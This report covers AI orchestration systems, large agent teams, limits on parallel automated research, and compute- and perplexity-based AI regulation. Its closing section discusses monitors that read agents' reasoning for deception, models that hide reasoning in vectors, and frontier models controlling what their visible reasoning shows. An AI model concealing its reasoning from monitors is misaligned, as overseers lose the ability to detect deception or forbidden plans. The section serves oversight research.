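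The second stage uses long programming jobs in coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. A model may plan well but edit files unreliably, which doesn't show up in its answers to single questions. The only feedback is whether the job succeeded, so Sakana AI uses the same evolutionary method as for Trinity.

Fugu can choose a different worker at each turn of a job. On Terminal-Bench, it often let GPT-5.5 build a program and brought in Opus when something went wrong. Switching takes extra computation because one model can't use another's KV cache, so the new worker has to process the whole history again, or at least everything since its own last turn. This doesn't matter for single questions, where Fugu needs little more compute than the chosen worker alone.

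### Fugu-Ultra writes the whole plan

The stronger version builds on the Conductor, which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction in ordinary language, the ID number of the worker model that will carry it out, and a list of the earlier results that worker may see. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to write the code using the first model's answer.

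Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning on only 960 problems. A plan that the software could not read earned 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer earned 0.5, and a correct answer earned 1. Early in training, the Conductor gave sensible instructions but didn't have the worker models check one another. By the end, it used planners, checkers and rounds of revision, although nobody had shown it which arrangement suited which problem.

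Fugu-Ultra extends this method to jobs that use tools. Workers within one plan can't see one another's tool use unless the plan allows it. Without this rule, later workers tended to follow the first one's approach and added little. But in later exchanges with the user, all workers can see the records of earlier plans, so they don't need to find the same files again.

Independent checking can find errors that a model misses in its own work. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 had to set up a server for software packages and reported that it could reach the server. Fugu-Ultra then asked Opus to list everything that might be wrong. Opus found that GPT-5.5's test had reached a server left over from an earlier attempt, and GPT-5.5 used this to complete the task. The example is persuasive, but Sakana AI selected it, and a second copy of GPT-5.5 with the same instruction might have found the error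 too.

### Results against each worker

The table compares both versions of Fugu with whichever of the three named workers did best on each test.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT) |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT) |
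| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus) |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus, GPT) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT) |
| MRCR v2 (long-text retrieval) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT) |

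GPT-5.5 was the best single worker, averaging 70.5 over all 11 tests. Choosing the best worker for each test with hindsight would give 72.8. Plain Fugu averaged 71.9 and Fugu-Ultra 74.4. As with Trinity, more than half of the gain over the best single model could come from matching models to types of task. Plain Fugu sometimes failed to match them well. On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 10 points below Opus and about the same as GPT-5.5.

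Some of these differences may come from how the tests were run. Sakana AI ran Fugu itself but took most of the other scores from the models' providers or from public leaderboards, and the software around a model can change its score. On LiveCodeBench, where Fugu-Ultra had its largest lead, Sakana AI repaired a fault in the testing software that had rejected valid programs. The other models' scores came from an outside website, so the lead is too large if that site did not make the same repair. For SciCode, Sakana AI also updated software packages and took the other models' scores from a leaderboard.

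Some smaller experiments used the same setup for every model. In one, agents had 123 attempts to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average final loss was 0.9774 bits per byte and the best single model's was 0.9781, but individual runs varied by more than this difference. In another, the models wrote programs to work out the reading order of scattered characters in old Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 and the best single model 0.642, a clear lead, though on only 25 pages.

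The technical report gives no costs or token counts and doesn't compare Fugu-Ultra with repeated attempts by the best worker. Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, offers subscriptions and pay-as-you-go plans but lists no prices. A five-step plan can easily use five or more times as much compute as a single answer, since later workers read the earlier results. A fair test would give Opus five attempts at each SWE-Bench Pro task and tell it to check them and choose one. If Opus then matched Fugu-Ultra's 73.7, the gain would come from the extra attempts and not from combining different models.

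Sakana AI argues that orchestration can raise performance without more training compute, but this doesn't count the compute that other companies used to train the worker models, at least three of which are frontier models.

### When one model is best at everything

Routing becomes less useful as one model pulls ahead. Suppose model A in the earlier example improves from 70 to 85 correct answers and model B stays at 65. If B now solves only 3 questions that A misses, a perfect router scores 88, so the possible gain has fallen from 10 points to 3. Any gain is also harder to obtain, because A alone solves 23 of the 26 questions that only one model solves. To beat using A every time, a router has to choose correctly on more than 88% of those 26. A router that chose correctly on 80% of such questions, which was useful before, would now do worse than A.

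Even if one model is best on every test, others may do better on some questions, so a system that directs several models could still gain something. The nearest evidence is that the Conductor beat GPT-5 by 0.4 to 2.6 points on each of the five tests, out of seven, where GPT-5 was the best worker. But because the Conductor can call several models for one question, these small gains could also come from extra computation.

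The size of the gain also depends on which models the orchestrator can use. Sakana AI describes Fugu-Ultra as roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which were not in its pool because they weren't publicly available at the time. A combination of weaker models can therefore be a good substitute for a stronger model that a developer can't use. Once the stronger model is available, the orchestrator has to outperform it to justify the extra computation.

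A router also becomes outdated when new models are released. Fugu has one output for each worker, so Sakana AI presumably has to measure a new model's strengths and retrain the router before it can use that model well. The Conductor is more flexible because Nielsen and colleagues trained it further with a random selection of workers for each question, which taught it to plan for whichever models a user has.

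Even if one model were best at every question, a router could still get the same answers with less computation, as a cascade does. Many requests are easy enough for a much smaller model, and the router would only have to recognize them. The main risk would be sending a hard question to a model that can't answer it.

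## What do very large teams of agents add?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Teams of this size can use a lot of computation in a short time, but there is little evidence that they get more capability from each FLOP. In the best comparison at equal output, a team of far fewer than 10,000 agents took about a third as long as a single agent and scored about the same.

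### How the Navier–Stokes team worked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether smooth motion can ever break down. The agents proved that it can. A fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began on September 1 by giving groups of agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The company asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down.

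One of the easier problems asked the same question about a fluid without viscosity or an outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to work from. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. It also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. Once they had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in a form that a computer could check.

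Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent, but the actual total was lower because many agents joined partway through. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the writing was each agent's own work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Credit is in dispute because OpenAI began after hearing rumors of related work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, though it denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release.

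The result shows that thousands of agents can use a great deal of computation to produce a proof within days, but not that they used it efficiently, because OpenAI reported no comparison. A fair test could compare them with 10,000 agents that can't exchange messages, or with 100 agents working for about a year, using the same number of tokens. Part of the success could also be due to the model, which was new and much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, or to the people who decided which problem to concentrate on and when to share insights between groups.

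The computation was probably small compared with training. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens takes about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Even if reading took ten times as much computation as writing, the total would be less than 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

### Work that has to happen in order

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before. A hundred agents can share the other 95 hours and finish in just under 6 hours. Ten thousand agents need slightly more than 5, so the extra 9,900 save less than an hour. In general, if a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, n agents give a speed-up of

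1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s is 5%, the speedup is 6.9 with 10 agents and 16.8 with 100, and no number of agents can raise it above 20. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Kimi Team measured the same kind of bottleneck when they counted critical steps while training their orchestrator. For 10,000 agents to be half as productive as 10,000 separate workers, no more than about 0.01% of the work can be sequential.

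Searching for an idea is easier to divide than a job with fixed steps. If each approach to a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a thousand agents trying different approaches have a 63% chance of success in the time one attempt takes. One agent would need 1,000 attempts on average. The team saves a lot of time but hardly any computation, and the single agent could also learn from earlier failures.

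### When many agents beat one stronger agent

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap attempts or one expensive one. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) worked out mathematically when many cheap attempts are better. They consider a question with two possible answers and measure an agent by its margin, the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong. An agent that is right 52% of the time has a margin of 4 percentage points.

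The agents form a tree. Each group of b agents sends its answers to another agent, which takes a majority vote and passes the result up to the next layer. A vote among five independent agents with margins of 4 points is right about 53.7% of the time, so it nearly doubles the margin. Two things weaken this effect. Messages lose information, which multiplies the margin by a factor γ of at most 1. Agents also make the same mistakes, which the theory represents by a probability ρ that the whole group gives the same answer, so that voting adds nothing. Each layer then multiplies a small margin by

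α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

where g is the gain from a vote among independent agents, 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. With groups of five, γ at 0.9 and ρ at 0.2, α is 1.53. If α is 1 or less, each layer loses at least as much as it gains, and a deep enough tree does no better than a coin toss. With γ at 0.6, this happens to groups of five once ρ exceeds about 0.24.

An α above 1 is not enough for a team to beat a single agent with the same total compute budget. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's margin grows as compute to the power β. Suppose β is 0.2, and 25 agents in two layers use a quarter of the budget on messages. Each agent then has 3% of the budget for its own thinking, and its margin is about half that of a single agent with the full budget. Two layers of voting multiply this by 1.53², or 2.34, so the team's margin is about 16% larger than the single agent's.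 If β is 0.3, each team member starts with only 35% of the single agent's margin, and the team's final margin is 18% smaller than the single agent's.

The general condition is that log α / log b must be greater than β. In the example, the left side is 0.26. It can never exceed 0.5, so a team four times as large can at most double its margin. If a single agent improves faster than that with extra compute, this kind of team can't win by growing. Even a winning team eventually levels off, at about 98.6% correct with the values above, however many layers it has.

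The tree is useful only because context windows are limited. An ideal agent that could read every report would do at least as well as the tree, by the data processing inequality. An agent with a window of a million tokens could read 5,000 reports of 200 tokens each, so a team of 10,000 would need shorter reports or another layer.

These assumptions suit a vote much better than a research project. The agents don't divide the work, their messages contain only a yes or a no, and errors are equally correlated at every layer. In mathematics, by contrast, one correct proof is enough if software can check it, even if every other agent fails. Liu and colleagues tested the threshold for α only in simulations built on the same assumptions. The theory is still useful for showing that a large voting team needs accurate messages and agents that make different mistakes.

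### What larger teams gained in experiments

In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research, up to 1,024 copies of a GPT-5.6 model rebuilt large programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. They worked without an orchestrator. Each agent announced which part of the job it would take on, worked on a private copy of the code, tested its changes and merged them into the shared version. The table shows the percentage of tests that the finished programs passed. Pandoc, a document converter, was one of the five programs.

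| Agents | Agent-hours | Pandoc | Average of five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 33.9 | 19.3 |
| 8 | 48 | – | 20.7 |
| 32 | 192 | – | 26.5 |
| 128 | 768 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| 1,024 | 6,144 | 55.1 | – |

Larger teams score higher, but each gain takes far more computation than the last. On Pandoc, going from 128 agents to 1,024 added 4 points but used eight times as many agent-hours. Zhan and colleagues kept only the time limit the same across team sizes, so it is unclear what one agent would achieve in 768 hours.

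Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) made the fairer comparison in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 12 billion active parameters to work as a company, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. Every agent shares the same weights and learns from the team's result, whereas Moonshot AI froze its workers' weights. The team scored an average of 3.6 points higher than a single agent across 16 benchmarks, though using a team did not help with coding. A single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of that gain. Eight independent attempts, with a selector to choose among them, scored about as well as the team. The researchers estimated that the team ran about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the independent attempts.

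The training seems to matter, because when two other models worked in the same company structure without it, their scores fell on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so the number per agent, which was lowest with about eight agents, is a misleading guide to the best team size. For example, if one agent uses 10,000 tokens and eight agents use 4,000 each, use per agent falls by 60% while the total more than triples. The experiment also didn't measure whether the applications got better as teams grew, so eight is not necessarily the best size for either quality or cost.

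### Does cooperation make extra calls more useful?

A stuck system can waste computation indefinitely, so at some point it is better to start again from scratch. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, measured when that point comes. WybeCoder writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs. One agent writes the program, and software splits the proof into separate goals for other agents to work on in parallel. If an agent concludes that its goal cannot be proved, it requests a change to the program. The system keeps the proofs that still apply, so later agents can build on earlier work.

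With GPT-5 on the Clever benchmark, up to about 1,200 calls, it was better to give more calls to one cooperating system than to divide them between two separate copies. For a sequential agent, which revises its own work after each error message, dividing the calls became better at 22. Cooperation therefore let one attempt make good use of about 55 times as many calls.

However, with GPT-5, the team solved fewer of the Clever tasks (46.6%) than sequential agents did (53.8%), even though the team had a limit of 1,024 calls per task and the sequential agents had 512. Sequential agents also did better with both Claude models that Gloeckle and colleagues tested, and only Gemini 3 Pro did better in a team. A team may still be useful for problems too large for any single attempt. The system verified Heapsort, a sorting method that is hard to prove correct, using 357 subagents, but only after people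 had divided the program into three parts.

### Could coordination slow automated AI research?

If AI systems take over AI research, better algorithms could let the same chips run more automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could greatly accelerate progress even though new ideas get harder to find. Trammell's report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), objects that standard models of the loop assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

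Extra researchers, unlike extra factories, add nothing if they repeat each other's discoveries. They help only if they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Experiments also take time, because the steps of a training run must happen in sequence. Trammell therefore argues that the tools available at any moment limit how many researchers a project can use. If a laboratory can coordinate only 10,000 agents productively, but better algorithms let its chips run 40,000, the extra 30,000 add nothing until coordination improves.

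If this ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard forecast is unchanged. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates sharply, but later. If it rises much more slowly, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The strongest reply is that a laboratory can use better algorithms to improve its agents' judgment or make each one think faster, instead of running more of them. Faster thinking shortens the sequential part of the reasoning. Trammell accepts that more intelligent agents could speed up research in this way, and that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share everything they find. The reply is weaker for experiments, because even very clever agents have to wait a month for a month-long training run to finish.

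Some forecasts already account for diminishing returns to extra researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes an exponent of 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers, so 50 times as many researchers do only about 3.2 times as much. Each doubling of the number of researchers still adds 23%, whereas a doubling adds nothing above Trammell's ceiling. The two assumptions differ most for the very large populations that matter in these forecasts.

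Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The closest results so far are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat one on three of four tasks but did no better on the fourth, which was to improve how a small language model trains. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), parallel agents without assigned work kept building the same feature. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), however, reports that agents with specialized roles and shared findings wrote programs for AI chips that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those from agents exploring independently. This suggests that better organization can raise the limit on what a team can achieve, but it doesn't show whether that limit would rise as fast as the number of agents.

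## Can rules based on training compute keep up?

Lawmakers in the European Union and California use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but it is becoming less useful for predicting what the finished system can do. Better methods let a new model match an older one with a fraction of the compute, and adding memory or coordination between models after training hardly changes the total. Rules could instead depend on a developer's size, on tests of complete systems or on how well a model predicts text, but each of these has gaps too.

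### The thresholds in the EU and California

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The model is then classified as having systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it falls below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. A lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but it isn't decisive. A smaller model may still be general enough to qualify, while a larger one built only to forecast the weather probably isn't, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

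California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts computation from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Anyone who releases such a "frontier model" must publish a report about it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Unlike the EU, California has no procedure for adding a model below the threshold because of its abilities.

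Compute is a reasonable sign of ability when developers use similar methods, because loss falls fairly predictably as compute grows. Developers can also estimate compute before training, when nobody knows the model's test scores. For example, the 6ND rule gives about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which is above the EU threshold and about an eighth of California's. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can apply them before training, how simple they are and whether outsiders can verify them. Compute does well on the first two criteria.

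### The same ability with a quarter of the compute

Suppose a company trained a model in 2024 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. A rival later develops a recipe with a compute-equivalent gain of 4 at that size. The rival's model reaches the same ability with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold, so the presumption covers the old model but not the new one. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a fourfold gain takes about 15 months. At Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year, it takes about seven months.

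Some of the world's most capable models may already fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53. According to Radar Digital, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some record-setting ones, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Whether those models fall outside the definition depends on whether that figure includes all the computation the law counts.

Lawmakers could lower the thresholds. The European Commission can do so without a new law, and Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason. In California, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature. But a threshold that tracked a fixed level of ability would have to fall quickly. If it fell by a factor of three each year, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would drop below 10²³ in a little over four years and would then apply to many small developers.

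Whether a threshold should rise or fall also depends on its purpose. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the EU chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models, a group that changes over time. If the largest training budgets keep growing, a threshold for that purpose should rise. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall, so a single number can't serve both purposes.

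### Memory and teams leave the count unchanged

Taking notes doesn't change an agent's weights, so its training compute stays the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 became much better at AppWorld after ACE built it a playbook, which took about 40 million tokens of practice. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so this practice used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 2N rule, less than a three-millionth of the EU threshold. Even if a law counted this computation, the model's total would barely change.

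The same is true of coordination. The thousands of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem probably used less than 1% of the compute in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Conductor, the research system behind Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra, directs much larger models but has only 7 billion parameters, so its training would normally fall far below either threshold. The models it directs may exceed the thresholds, but then the legal duties fall on the companies that trained those models, not on the company that combined them.

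SB 53 deals with combined systems only indirectly. Harm from a frontier model working with other software can count as a catastrophic risk if the model materially contributed to it. Developers must publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial. The law does not specify whether adding a lasting memory would qualify.

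### Would a limit on compute stop better methods?

The current thresholds only trigger duties, but some researchers have proposed capping the compute that developers may use. Such a cap would also restrict the experiments that lead to better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how much difference this would make. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip runs at about 1,000 teraFLOP per second, where one teraFLOP is a trillion operations.

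| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware, teraFLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | – |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

Eight H100s at full speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about an hour and a half. The two columns measure different things, as ZeRO shows. It barely changes the mathematics, so its inventors could test it without training whole models, but they needed a lot of chips. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of FLOP.

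Barnett found that about half of the 36 would have been possible even under a cap of eight H100s, or of the total compute it took to train GPT-2. The true share may be higher, because researchers under a cap would economize. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that US limits on chip exports probably won't slow the development of better methods in rival countries.

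The estimates leave out a lot because published papers seldom report failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often omits the larger runs that show it still works at scale. Barnett also had no access to the methods of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and did not study reinforcement learning. Excluding innovations that used almost no compute, compute per innovation was rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be about 10²⁴ FLOP on hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level could slow progress.

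A more basic problem is that Barnett counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attributed most progress to gains that depend on scale. The chief one was the transformer's, which they put at about 350-fold for 2023 training budgets. Compute therefore still matters, even if good ideas take little of it. Researchers under a strict cap could still have invented the transformer, but nobody could have trained a model large enough to get most of the benefit or to find out how large the benefit was.

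This argument supports very low caps better than it supports current thresholds. The estimate of 350 applies to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and a developer can use more than 700 times as much before reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can also copy a method that a larger company tested and published, without repeating the expensive experiments.

### Looking at the developer or the complete system

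One alternative is to regulate developers by size. SB 53 does this only in part, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have also trained a model above the compute threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill after opposition, raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and dropping models below the compute threshold. A rule based on revenue or research spending alone would cover a large company's efficient models as well as its expensive ones. But it would miss a small company with a powerful system, and legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

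Regulators could also require large developers to report on their work as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research the company's AI systems do, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. These measurements could show whether a developer is getting much more out of the same chips, which a compute threshold for single models can't do.

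Tests of complete systems address the problem most directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes tests that simulate a large part of a threat from beginning to end. For biological weapons, novices would carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help an attacker. The same design works for a model with memory and tools, or for a team of agents.

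The tested system has to resemble the one people will use. If a rule set a limit of 45% on WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass on its own (40.5%) but fail with ReasoningBank's notes (48.8%). WebArena tests harmless website tasks, but a test of dangerous abilities would have the same problem.

Testers also have to choose a budget, because a large team can do much better than one agent, as in *Agensh*. A test with one agent would underestimate what a well-funded user could do, but a test with a thousand is very expensive. A practical compromise is to test several team sizes and see how quickly the score rises. Regulators would need to allow a margin for better memory systems that appear after the test, and the results would still come too late for a developer to know before training which rules apply.

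### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier.

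Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms, GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5, and the 0.76 of the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics corresponds to 2.1. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain estimate that log-perplexity has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer about five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

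Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. The two models in the example above, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have about the same perplexity if the gain came from pretraining, so a limit on perplexity would apply to them equally.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he objected to using it as a basis for limits, saying that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that such limits would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, as Lorica notes, and laboratories could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

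OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's pretraining loss would have allowed most of that progress.

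Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, particularly because companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

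A developer can game a perplexity limit by making a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Even a probability of one in a million for tokens that make up 1% of the test would add about 0.13 to the average loss, making a model with a loss of 0.76 look almost as weak as GPT-4. An auditor would probably notice such a crude trick, but would find it harder to tell whether a new way of splitting text into tokens, or a new training objective, is an honest improvement or an attempt to avoid the limit.

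Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that laboratories discover but don't use. Researchers would keep finding better methods under a cap, and a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly, or others might steal the methods. They still support the proposal because a delay is useful even if some of the lost progress returns later. But they would also limit research on pretraining methods.

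Like a compute limit, a perplexity limit misses gains from memory and from teams of models, because neither memory nor teamwork changes the base model's predictions. Perplexity can also rank new designs misleadingly. For example, the model by Tandon and colleagues that trains on its input had a lower loss on long texts than a model with full attention, but was far worse at recalling details.

### Systems that change and reasoning that stays hidden

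With continual learning, the system a customer uses after six months is no longer the one the developer tested, and a million users with personal weights would have a million different versions. Written notes are easier to supervise than changed weights, because people can read them, delete them or restore an earlier copy. For changed weights, an operator would have to keep the tested version, record the updates and regularly repeat the tests on a sample of the versions in use. If testers allow only small changes between tests, the system can learn less on the job.

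New designs could also make systems harder to watch while they work. Many developers use monitors, often other language models, that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of deception or forbidden plans. A looped model can do some of its reasoning in hidden vectors, which leaves the monitor less text to read. The developer can record the vectors, but researchers don't yet know how to turn them into a reliable account of the reasoning.

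Visible reasoning is already becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. These findings concern frontier models in general, so they don't show that looping or any other design caused the change. But a design that moves more of the reasoning out of the text would make the problem worse, and neither training compute nor perplexity would reveal it.
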